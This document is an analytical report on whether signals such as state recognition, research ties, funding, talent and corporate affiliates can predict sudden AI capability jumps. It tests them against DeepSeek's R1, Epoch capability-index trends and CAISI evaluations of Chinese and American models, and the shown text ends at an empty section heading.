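# Can State Recognition, Research Ties, Funding and Talent Predict Sudden Jumps in AI Capability?

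## What the indicators are and what they are meant to predict

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes release a model that governments, investors and competitors did not expect. Some analysts believe outsiders can predict such releases from a developer's standing with the state, links to research institutes, staff, money and sister companies. An early statement of this idea is *Predicting the Next ‘DeepSeek Event’*, which the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, published in its journal *China Brief* in February 2025.

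DeepSeek began in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek’s Background Raises Multiple Concerns*. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a free-to-download model that rivalled o1, then the most advanced reasoning model from the American company OpenAI. DeepSeek claimed to have spent only about $6 million training the model R1 was built on. The following week the chip maker Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, the largest such loss in US history according to Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025).

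Jamestown's article on prediction argues that observers might have foreseen DeepSeek's success from government recognition, closeness to top national research institutions, and a network of affiliates with proven technical skill. It hedges this claim considerably, calling the role of state backing "debatable" and acknowledging that no available evidence confirms the rumoured ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research body. It hedges less in predicting that the next "DeepSeek event" will probably come from a company "embedded in a similar network of beneficial affiliations". The article gives no date, list of candidates or probability for this prediction, and on a loose enough reading of "similar", almost any sizeable Chinese AI company would qualify.

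A second version appeared in early 2025 in an opinion piece, The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*. It concedes the benefit of "20/20 hindsight" and anticipates the objection that DeepSeek was a needle in the haystack of China's technology industry. It proposes starting with local policy. Hangzhou runs China's largest programme of computing vouchers, which refunds model developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year for the computing they buy, so analysts who followed such policies would have been watching companies from that city. This narrows the search, but because the scheme is for model developers in general, it gives analysts no basis for choosing which of them to watch.

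### Surroundings and output

An ecosystem indicator is an observable fact about a developer's surroundings, such as an official designation or a wealthy parent company. A technical signal is evidence from the developer's own output: its papers, earlier models, prices, code, and scores on benchmarks (standard tests that allow comparison between models). Ecosystem indicators appeal to government analysts because reading them takes no training in machine learning, and many of them exist before a company has released anything. But an indicator such as a government certificate adds little if the company's last model and last paper are already enough to predict its next release.

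The line between technical signals and ecosystem indicators is not always clear. Recorded Future, a company that sells threat intelligence, counted the papers from Chinese institutions at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, between 2021 and 2024. Tsinghua University had the most, with 643. The contents of those papers are a technical signal, but the count by institution is an ecosystem indicator because it describes a place where researchers work rather than any particular model.

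Lists of indicators often mix the two. Recorded Future compares China and the United States on government and venture funding, regulation, talent, model performance, computing capacity and how widely people adopt the technology. It advises governments to monitor company developments, research investment, applications and patents. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, names capital, talent and data as key inputs of the Chinese industry. Both lists are meant for assessing a national industry, which is different from picking out one company. A country can score well on every item while it remains unclear which of its developers will succeed next.

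### How a fact about surroundings could predict anything

An ecosystem indicator might cause capability, as when a grant pays for chips used to train a model. It might instead reveal what insiders already know, for example when an official or investor has seen a company's work and then acts publicly on that knowledge. Or it might follow success, in which case it comes too late to predict that success.

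Each possibility needs a different test. If an indicator causes capability, companies that receive it should improve more than similar companies that do not. If it reveals inside knowledge, it can be useful even when the benefit attached to it has no value, but only if the people who award it judge well and reject most candidates. If it follows success, it will come after the release, or after an earlier model that made the company well known. Even a late honour can correlate with future success, because a company that succeeded once may well succeed again, but an analyst could have learned the same thing sooner from the earlier model.

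*State recognition* is a public act by which a government singles out a firm, and its different forms involve all three mechanisms. China's national "high-tech enterprise" designation could cause capability, since Jamestown lists tax breaks, funding, help with recruitment and access to government procurement among its benefits. A seat on a standards body brings no comparable resources and could at most reveal esteem. Such seats can also go to companies because they are already large. Recorded Future reports that in July 2023 China's AI standards group set up a team on large models whose corporate members were Baidu, Huawei, Qihoo 360, China Mobile, iFlytek and Alibaba. The team did not include DeepSeek, which was then newly founded.

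Some state recognition comes after a jump in capability. *DeepSeek's Collision Course with Xi* (Panwar, 2025) notes that DeepSeek's head attended a meeting of business leaders with President Xi Jinping in February 2025. R1 had been released weeks earlier. Policy can also follow a breakthrough, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) dates a new era of Chinese AI policy from DeepSeek's.

*Research ties* could increase a company's capability by bringing it ideas and graduates from an institute. A joint project could also be evidence of the company's capability, because scientists who agree to work with a company have usually looked at what it does. Being located nearby is much weaker evidence. Jamestown's case for DeepSeek rests partly on an office in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, where a great many companies can rent space.

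*Talent* overlaps with research ties, but it also reflects people's choices about where to work. A researcher who turns down other offers to join an obscure company may know about its chips or plans, and the move reveals some of that knowledge. Applications to a company that is already famous are much weaker evidence. Talent is also hard to use to identify one company, because good training is common among serious contenders. Recorded Future observed in May 2025 that Tsinghua faculty and graduates had founded all four of China's "new AI tigers": Baichuan, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu.

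*Funding and computing power* have the most direct causal link to capability. *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* (2025), Huw Roberts's commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, explains that under what developers call scaling laws, performance rises with the size of the model, the quantity of data and the computing used in training. Investment can also be a sign of inside knowledge if the investor has examined the company closely. DeepSeek is an awkward case for these indicators, however. The market was startled by how little the company said it had spent on its final training run, though Roberts stresses that the full cost, with hardware, staff and experiments, was much higher. A tally of budgets would not have captured DeepSeek's gains in efficiency.

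*Affiliates* are parents, subsidiaries, sister companies and corporate backers. They can lend staff, hardware and patents, and an outsider can learn something about the people in charge from the affiliates' own record. *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* (Liu, 2026) mentions that Alibaba backs Moonshot, and an analyst could count that fact twice, under both funding and affiliates.

### What counts as a surprise

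A surprise in AI capability can be a frontier jump or an unexpected entrant. The frontier is the best capability that any model has shown at a given date, and a frontier jump is a release that raises the best score well above the recent trend. An unexpected entrant is a developer that observers thought was far behind until it released a model close to the frontier. DeepSeek was an unexpected entrant, because R1 competed with o1 but did not leave it far behind. Ecosystem indicators look better suited to finding entrants than predicting frontier jumps. A frontier jump can come from a company that everyone already watches, and the established leaders all have money, staff and official contacts, so these indicators would hardly distinguish one leader from another.

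Roberts denies that DeepSeek's release was a turning point. He reserves the phrase "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957, for a case in which a rival surpasses American capabilities. This criterion concerns the ranking of countries, which could change without a frontier jump if a Chinese model edged past the American ones while progress stayed on trend. An American laboratory could also produce a frontier jump that left the ranking unchanged.

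The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell the categories apart in the first days. *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that K3 appeared to be catching up with the best American models, which would make Moonshot an unexpected entrant. K3 also led a ranking of front-end coding (the part of a website or program that users see) run by the evaluation company Arena, but first place in one ranking of one skill does not establish whether the frontier itself jumped. Arena's chief executive spoke of open Chinese models surpassing closed American ones, while the analyst Patrick Moorhead called the response an overreaction.

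Forecasters also have to specify whether they are predicting who will cause a surprise, when it will happen, or how large it will be. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Riekhof and Lin, 2026), an essay for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, describes two older cases that show the difference between the first two questions. By its account, the Soviet atomic test of August 1949 came at least five years before American intelligence expected it. The agencies were watching the right country but had the date wrong. Sputnik startled Americans because a country they considered backward launched a satellite first.

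Ecosystem indicators mostly help predict who will make a sudden jump in capability. Holidays and political events may be a better guide to when a model will be released. Several Chinese companies timed new products around the Spring Festival holiday in February 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Chinese AI rivals intensify competition as DeepSeek prepares new model launch*, and O'Brien thought it unlikely to be a coincidence that K3 appeared just before Xi opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Such timing doesn't indicate how good a model will be. A yes-or-no state designation doesn't indicate the size of a jump either, whereas money and chips can at least be measured in amounts.

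### Who is surprised

Riekhof and Lin define a strategic technological surprise as a development that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response. The surprised party must be a decision maker responsible for policy in the area. Riekhof and Lin accept that, because the definition includes the response, the officials who react to a surprise partly determine whether it counts as strategic. Predicting strategic surprises therefore requires predicting how governments will behave as well as how good models will be.

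An AI release can surprise some people and not others. Riekhof and Lin say that R1 shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers. Amy Zegart, who helped to found the Hoover laboratory behind their essay, told a Stanford gathering in June 2026 that "surprises are not surprises to everybody". *Beyond DeepSeek*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), likewise says that keen analysts had followed DeepSeek early and that scientists knew some of its methods.

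Other accounts don't fit this well. The Cipher Brief reports that many of America's leading AI developers were surprised. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek* that even China's own AI community rarely mentioned DeepSeek before December 2024. The accounts may be compatible, because a researcher could have expected a strong Chinese model soon and still have had no idea that DeepSeek would build it. If so, the experts didn't know which developer it would be, which is what ecosystem indicators are supposed to tell them.

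Expectations also change. By February 2026 Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a consultant in Beijing quoted by The Express Tribune, thought the real surprise would be if new Chinese models were "underwhelming". Five months later K3 still caught the American industry off guard. A fair test of any indicator therefore needs a record of what people expected beforehand, or a measured trend, because after a jump people can easily believe they saw it coming.

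### How to grade a warning sign

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a region has 1,000 thunderstorms, of which 10 produce a tornado. The base rate, meaning how often the event occurs in the whole group, is 1 per cent. Suppose also that radar shows rotation in 8 of the 10 tornado storms and in 99 of the other 990. Rotation then appears in 80 per cent of the storms that produce a tornado and 10 per cent of those that don't. Its likelihood ratio is the first rate divided by the second, which is 8.

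The two numbers are combined by multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio. The odds of a tornado start at 1 to 99 and rise to 8 to 99 after the radar shows rotation, which is a probability of about 7.5 per cent. If a forecaster warned at every rotation, 99 of every 107 warnings would be false alarms, meaning that no tornado followed. Most of the warnings are wrong even though the sign is a good one, because tornadoes are rare. Surprise releases are rare too, and designations such as "high-tech enterprise" are common.

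A dark sky, by contrast, might precede all 10 tornadoes but also 940 of the 990 harmless storms, which gives it a likelihood ratio barely above one. Someone who studied only the tornadoes would find a dark sky every time and might think it an excellent predictor. A study of DeepSeek alone has the same problem, since it can show that the company had certain ties but not how many unremarkable companies had them too. Forecasters also can't multiply likelihood ratios freely, because indicators can overlap. Two radars that detect the same rotation provide little more evidence than one, and Alibaba's stake in Moonshot is a single fact even if it counts toward several indicators.

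Lead time is the interval between the sign and the event. If it is too short, people can't prepare. Ecosystem indicators tend to appear too early to show when the event will happen. High-Flyer's technology company, for example, first received its high-tech designation in 2020, at least four years before R1, so the designation gave little help in predicting R1's date.

The US National Weather Service has formal targets for false alarms, the share of tornadoes it detects and lead times. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* (2025) found that the service had met its false-alarm target in 9 of the last 12 years but had consistently missed its detection and lead-time targets. The false-alarm and detection targets conflict because a forecaster who warns less often raises fewer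 false alarms but misses more tornadoes. The service's warnings can be graded because it logs each one before the outcome is known. The equivalent for AI developers would be a list of every company that had a given indicator, with the date it appeared, including the companies that never made a sudden jump in capability.

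## Benchmark records: which releases broke with the trend

To grade an indicator, an analyst first needs a list of the releases it should have predicted. Benchmark scores are a better source for this list than press coverage, because reporters and investors react to who made a model and what it costs as well as to how good it is. The list still depends on which benchmarks the analyst combines and which past trend a new model has to beat.

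### Measuring a departure from the trend

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from educational testing, where it is used to compare students who took different tests. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the calculation estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so a good result on a hard benchmark counts for more than the same result on an easy one. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, leaves release dates and computing power out of the calculation, so any steady rise in scores over time is not built into the method.

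An analyst can look for a jump by fitting a line through the scores of models that set a record on release, then measuring how far a new model lands above it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set the record at 130.0 on 20 June 2024. On 12 September OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one that works through a problem in steps before it answers), which scored 135.8, a gain of 5.8 points in 84 days. The trend since 2024 has been roughly 15 points a year, or about 3.5 points in 84 days, so o1-preview gained about 2.3 points more than the trend implied. Epoch's 90 per cent range for o1-preview runs from 132.2 to 139.3, so the gain could have been as small as 2 points or as large as 9.

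Nobody in June 2024 had the figure of 15 points a year, either. The record rose by 3.8 points in the fifteen months between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or about 3 points a year. A forecaster who extended that pace would have expected less than one more point by September, and o1-preview would have looked like a jump of about 5 points.

Epoch's analysis of September 2026 fits two lines, one rising 6 points a year for models without reasoning training and one rising 14 points a year for the reasoning models that followed. The o1-preview model scores about 3 points above the first line and 1.5 points below the second. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that progress sped up from about 8 points a year to 15 in April 2024, five months before o1-preview appeared. The earlier analysis also found an acceleration outside the ECI. Progress sped up by 40 per cent in October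 2024 on a measure from the research group METR, which tracks how long a task AI systems can complete.

Each of the September lines has a band around it that should contain the next record-setting model nine times in ten. The old trend's band contained o1-preview but not the full o1 model, which scored 142.7 on 17 December 2024. That score was more than 3 points above the top of the band, making o1 the clearest frontier jump in Epoch's table. All 13 record-setting models from September 2024 to June 2026, including o1, fall inside the reasoning line's band, but this was nearly guaranteed because Epoch fitted the line to those same models.

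### DeepSeek V3 and R1 on the same scale

On 26 December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, the model underlying R1. It scored 133.1, which was 9.6 points below o1 but only 2 points below Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model without reasoning training. R1 followed 25 days later and did not move the frontier. It scored 139.7, which was 3 points below o1, which had come out 34 days earlier, and about 2.6 points below the reasoning line.

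R1 was still a remarkable result for DeepSeek. On the day it came out, o1 was the only model in Epoch's table with a higher score. Google released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a day later, but it scored lower, at 136.2. R1 held second place for eleven days, until OpenAI's smaller o3-mini overtook it on 31 January. An analyst who had ranked Chinese developers by ECI score that autumn would have picked Alibaba rather than DeepSeek, because Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had the highest Chinese score in the table before V3, at 129.1.

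DeepSeek narrowed its gap with the frontier in months but not in points. Its V2 model, released in May 2024, and R1 were both 3 points behind the record at the time. But the record had barely risen in the year before V2, and GPT-4 had reached V2's level about fourteen months earlier, whereas R1 was only about one month behind OpenAI. The gap in months is uncertain because Epoch's 90 per cent range for V2's score extends up to 127.1. At that score, V2 would have beaten GPT-4, and the first model to match it would have been GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released only four weeks before V2. DeepSeek would then have been about a month behind with both models.

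### Whether the cost was a surprise

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that DeepSeek's low costs should not have surprised anyone. He noted that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, and guessed that these gains cut the cost of a given level of capability by a factor of about 4 each year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier for "a few $10M's", so he reasoned that a model of equal quality should have cost 3 to 4 times less by the end of 2024. He also judged V3 to be worse than the American models by a factor of about 2 in effective computing, and called that estimate generous to DeepSeek. Combining the two factors, he concluded that a training cost about 8 times lower than the American one would have been "totally normal".

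If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost, say, $30 million, the expected cost for V3 is just under $4 million, so DeepSeek's claimed figure of about $6 million is slightly worse than the trend. Amodei thought R1 was even less interesting than V3. It added a stage of reinforcement learning (training by reward for correct answers) to V3 and, in his view, essentially replicated o1. This stage was new enough that very small sums bought large gains, so for a short time any company with a strong base model could do the same. The one novelty he conceded was that the first company to demonstrate the expected savings was Chinese.

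Amodei's argument depends on two uncertain estimates. He puts the yearly gain at 4, but notes that his team estimated it at 1.68 in a 2020 paper. He says that progress has probably sped up since then and that the older figure leaves out hardware and other efficiencies. With 1.68, the expected cost of V3 in the example rises to about $9 million, and DeepSeek beats the trend. The factor of 2 for quality is also open to dispute. Epoch scores V3 about 3 points above the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 1 point below the version Anthropic released in October 2024. If the models were about equal, the expected cost is $7.5 million, again a little above what DeepSeek claimed. Amodei would presumably reply that Claude was much better at real-world coding, which an average over benchmarks can miss.

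He was also far from neutral, since he runs a competitor and wrote the essay to defend restrictions on chip exports to China. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's costs. Even so, the alternative inputs change his answer by only about a factor of 2, and none of them supports the popular claim he was attacking, that DeepSeek did for $6 million what had cost American companies billions.

A different objection concerns R1-Zero, a sister model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples. The ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark team considered R1-Zero significantly more important than R1, and Amodei's essay doesn't discuss it. If the American laboratories had not yet tried this method, DeepSeek had done more than replicate o1. Outsiders don't know whether they had, because those laboratories keep their methods private.

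The measurements therefore support calling R1 an unexpected entrant. Its capability was below a level OpenAI had already shown, and its cost was within about a factor of 2 of what an informed insider expected. No one could have predicted from either trend who would develop it.

### The gap between Chinese models and the frontier in 2026

The table below uses Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026. The last column gives the time since any model first scored at least as high.

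| Model | Release | ECI | Record at the time | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | 127.6 | 3.0 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 142.7 | 9.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 142.7 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 140.6 | 147.5 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | 161.7 | 12.5 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 162.5 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
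| Qwen 3.8 Max | August 2026 | 156.4 | 162.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (update) | August 2026 | 155.2 | 162.5 | 7.3 | 6.2 |

No later model in the table came as close to the record as R1 did. DeepSeek's next flagship, V4 Pro, was further behind on release than V3 had been. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and found nearly the same gap, putting it about eight months behind the American frontier and close to GPT-5.

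CAISI's method resembles Epoch's. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a benchmark task depends only on the difference between the model's capability and the task's difficulty. Each additional 200 points on its capability scale triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

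DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of only about two months. The two estimates differ because they rest on different tests. On a public maths contest from 2025, V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100, too close to the maximum to distinguish them well. On PortBench, an unpublished programming test built by CAISI, the scores were 44 and 78 per cent. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it did not choose them to make DeepSeek look bad. It does have an institutional stake, because the Trump administration's AI plan assigns it to assess Chinese models and it is part of the government that competes with them. Epoch's figure of 8.5 months eases that concern, although the two suites are not fully independent because they share some benchmarks.

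One of the widest gaps was on cyber tasks, where V4 Pro solved an estimated 32 per cent of a set of difficult hacking challenges, against 71 per cent for GPT-5.5. A model that trails on such a test can still do damage. In a controlled test, GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

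Kimi K3 is the strongest candidate for a second DeepSeek in 2026. O'Brien quoted the head of Arena predicting that further results would keep K3 "at the top of the pack". K3 ranked eighth on the ECI, behind only models from OpenAI and Anthropic and ahead of every model Google, Meta and xAI had released by then. It scored 6 points above Moonshot's previous best model, K2.6, which was less than three months old. A rate of 14 points a year would produce a gain of about 3 points in that time. K3 was thus a jump for Moonshot and an impressive entry near the frontier, but it scored below the range in which Epoch expected the next record.

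The Chinese releases of the following months affected prices more than rankings. DeepSeek offered its V4.1 Flash model at such a discount in September 2026 that shares in MiniMax, Z.ai and Alibaba plummeted, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*. DeepSeek described its October revision as minor. In an October ranking that appears in International Business Times' *Can DeepSeek Compete With OpenAI, Google and Anthropic?*, V4.1 Flash scored 39.5, behind two other small, fast models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 40.9 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at 43.4.

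V4.1 Flash looks much stronger when it can use tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, it scored 36.8 without tools against 56.3 for Claude Opus 5, but 63.9 against 63.6 when both could search and run code. Claude Opus 5 dated from July, so tying with it in November did not put V4.1 Flash level with the frontier. The scores come from OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*, a Korean comparison of recent Chinese models, which also reports that Tencent acknowledges a remaining gap in research-level mathematics and long programming tasks, and that Alibaba released a preview of Qwen4-Max without benchmark scores.

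### Frontier jumps at the American laboratories

All 18 models that set an overall ECI record between March 2023 and June 2026 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Forecasters therefore needed no indicators to narrow down which company would next advance the frontier. It was harder to predict when one of the three would advance it by an unusual amount, and whether that happened in 2026 depends on the measure used.

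OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, illustrates the disagreement. Epoch's trend line, fitted just before the release, predicted a score of about 165.3 for that week. Astra scored 166, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The comparison is slightly inexact because Epoch refits its scores as new results arrive, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 161 to 162 between the two analyses. Still, extending the trend line would have predicted Astra's score to within about a point.

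Astra stood out on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best model it tested scored about 0.5 per cent. In July, it measured Claude Opus 5 at 30.2 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test), which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

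The score depended heavily on the harness. At the "low" reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5 per cent with the first harness and 98.0 per cent with the second. Part of the apparent jump may therefore come from better memory management in the harness rather than from the model itself. The 62.7 per cent score is safer to compare with those of earlier models, and it is still about double the July score.

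Even within the ECI, whether a release counts as a jump can depend on the subject. Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software engineering version, 3 points behind Claude Fable 5.1. An analyst would therefore record a jump for OpenAI that month in mathematics but not in programming.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had raised a similar problem in the spring. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists it in April at 159.2 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the highest of ten models. Epoch's trend line for that month runs from 159.3 to 160.4. The two scales may not match, but if they do, Mythos Preview was on trend for general capability. It was above the earlier trend on the cyber tasks of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). A government official worried about hacking would count the cyber result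 as the surprise.

The best candidate for a jump on the overall index (ECI) is Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 in November 2026. Bogaart and colleagues say this is above the trend for reasoning models before Astra. Epoch's September projection for that week was about 168, with 174 at the top of the band. But on 4 November Epoch moved the ECI to a new statistical model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, but scores from the new version can't safely be compared with a trend line from the old one.

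A perfect benchmark score doesn't show how much harder a test the model could have passed, so the analyst has to cap perfect scores somewhere. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, argues that the new index depends on where Epoch puts the cap. This would affect the strongest models most, because they have the most perfect scores.

Other evaluations of the same generation give Fable 5.2 a smaller lead or none. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that it overtook a Google model to top the index of the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, with a score of 65. The blogger thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it leads only at the most expensive setting, and that the top models tie at 62 one setting lower. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating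 Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a benchmark of professional tasks in areas such as chip design and finance. Epoch gave six models, including these two, real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Fable 5.2 may well be a frontier jump, but it is too early to record it as one.

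Ecosystem indicators could not have predicted when any of these releases would come, because the three leading laboratories had money, staff and official contacts throughout the period. Suppose a laboratory makes a frontier jump in 2 months out of 24 and is well funded in all 24. Funding is then present every month, whether or not there is a jump, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Knowing about the funding leaves the odds of a jump in any given month at 2 to 22.

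Analysts can, however, date a change in an indicator to a particular month, such as when a laboratory suddenly doubles its computing capacity or hires away a competitor's team, and check whether jumps tend to follow. Indicators could also distinguish between companies outside the top three, since some have money and official favour and others do not. They could have singled out DeepSeek before 2025, provided that the signs were visible in advance and most other Chinese developers lacked them.

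## DeepSeek reconstructed after the event

Several accounts written after R1's release trace DeepSeek's success back to signs that outsiders could have noticed. These accounts are easier to judge when the signs are listed by date alongside the models and papers DeepSeek was publishing at the time.

Most of the ecosystem indicators in the ledger below come from the Jamestown Foundation. The registration dates come from *DeepSeek* (2025), a profile that the data company Exovera compiled from Chinese business records eleven days after R1's release.

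| Date | Ecosystem indicator | Technical signal |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | High-Flyer Technology receives the national high-tech enterprise designation | |
| May to July 2023 | DeepSeek registers a Beijing company (16 May) and a Hangzhou company (17 July) | |
| November 2023 | Chinese press reports a research office in Zhongguancun, Beijing | DeepSeek's first models |
| December 2023 | High-Flyer Technology receives the designation again | |
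| January to February 2024 | Hangzhou lists High-Flyer Technology as an innovative small or medium-sized firm | Papers on model design and mathematical reasoning |
| May 2024 | | V2 and its low prices |
| November 2024 | | Preview of R1-Lite |
| 26 December 2024 | | V3 and its training cost |
| 20 January 2025 | Founder Liang Wenfeng meets Premier Li Qiang in the afternoon | R1, at about noon |
| Unknown, between May 2023 and February 2025 | Beijing DeepSeek joins the drafters of a data standard | |

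The ecosystem column has no new entry with a firm date between February 2024 and R1's release. During those eleven months, DeepSeek went from a little-known laboratory to second place on the ECI. An analyst who followed only official labels and addresses would have had no more reason to expect a surprise in December 2024 than in March.

### The labels and the office

An entry can serve as a warning only if outsiders could see it at the time, it was specifically about AI, and it came before the capability.

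High-Flyer's high-tech designation was public and early, but it covers all high technology, not just AI, and thousands of companies in the same province held it. In 2020 High-Flyer was a hedge fund that used machine learning to trade, and DeepSeek did not exist. The certificate lasts three years, so the 2023 award looks like a routine renewal. Hangzhou's label for innovative smaller firms was no more specific and went to more than a thousand other companies.

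An analyst would also have struggled to connect the designation to DeepSeek. Jamestown names the holder as Hangzhou High-Flyer Technology, but according to Exovera, the asset manager with that name stopped using it in December 2016. Another company in the group may have taken the name later, but neither account identifies which company held it in 2020. Exovera counts more than 30 companies linked to DeepSeek, its founders and its investors.

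The Beijing office is a better indicator. Chinese media reported it in November 2023, fourteen months before R1, in articles about the company's pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work a person can). The articles showed that High-Flyer was serious about AI research but gave little indication of whether the research would succeed. By then DeepSeek had also begun to release models, which readers could have tried.

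DeepSeek's office also gave rise to the rumour that the company was tied to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Forum users noticed that DeepSeek's address was No. 2, Academy of Sciences South Road, and that the academy's computing institute was at No. 6. Jamestown found no evidence for the tie. It also reports that Google and Intel shared DeepSeek's address, so the address is weak evidence of a state connection.

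Some public records, however, made DeepSeek look small. In the registry data that Exovera collected, the Beijing company had 14 employees enrolled in social insurance and the Hangzhou company had 4. Each had registered capital of 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million. These figures badly understate the laboratory's size, since Exovera elsewhere puts its research staff at 139, and a recruitment site listed the Beijing company as having between 100 and 499 employees. But an analyst screening thousands of companies by registry data might well have discarded DeepSeek as too small.

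### The seat on the data standard

Jamestown reports that Beijing DeepSeek was one of thirty "main drafting units" for a national standard on automated decisions based on personal information. Jamestown dates the plan to 21 March 2023. Beijing DeepSeek registered eight weeks later, so its name cannot have been on the plan in March.

Judging by the standard's title, someone probably updated the online plan after August 2023 and may have added DeepSeek's name at the same time. Jamestown gives a title that begins "Data Security Technology", but a draft that the national cybersecurity standards committee issued on 16 August 2023 still had the heading "Information Security Technology" (Mok 2023, *Secretariat of the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee, Information Security Technology*). The committee took comments until 15 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's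 *Opened consultation on draft standards regarding security requirements for automated decision-making*. The newer title is on the final standard, *GB/T 45392-2025* (2025), which the government issued on 28 March 2025.

DeepSeek was on the list by early February 2025, when Jamestown cited it, which leaves a window of almost 21 months in which it could have joined. It could have done so in the summer of 2023, when hardly anyone knew of it, or after V3 had made it famous in the industry. Without knowing when DeepSeek joined, nobody can count the seat as an early sign.

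The seat would be weak evidence of technical skill even if it had an early date. The standard covers the use of personal data in decisions about matters such as credit, insurance, jobs and advertising. An English machine translation of it lists about thirty drafting organisations, including the travel company Ctrip, the phone makers Honor and OPPO, and three law firms. "Beijing DeepQuest", evidently a literal rendering of DeepSeek's Chinese name, is second to last. The committee in charge already had more than 650 member organisations in May 2023, according to *内地数据安全和个人信息保护新发展* (Hong Yanqing, 2023), a set of slides by the standard's first-named drafter.

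### The premier's symposium

Liang's meeting with the premier is the most striking state recognition in the ledger, but the least useful for prediction. The newsletter Geopolitechs reports that DeepSeek released R1 at around noon on 20 January 2025 and that Liang then left for Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing, where he joined a symposium on the government's annual work report. He was the only guest from a company that builds large language models. The other speakers included two robotics experts, a hospital's deputy director and an Olympic gymnast.

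V3 had been public for 25 days by the time of the meeting and was reason enough to invite Liang, though the invitation could also have reflected inside knowledge of R1, since officials must have chosen the guests before it came out. Outsiders learned of Liang's attendance from state media after the meeting, when they could already download R1, so the lead time was zero or slightly negative.

ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* treats the invitation as a sign that top policymakers "have now officially taken notice" of a company that had "flown under the radar domestically". If this is right, the state recognized DeepSeek only after it had succeeded. ChinaTalk adds that Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, attended a similar symposium in January 2024. An analyst relying on that invitation would have focused on Baidu that year.

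### The technical column

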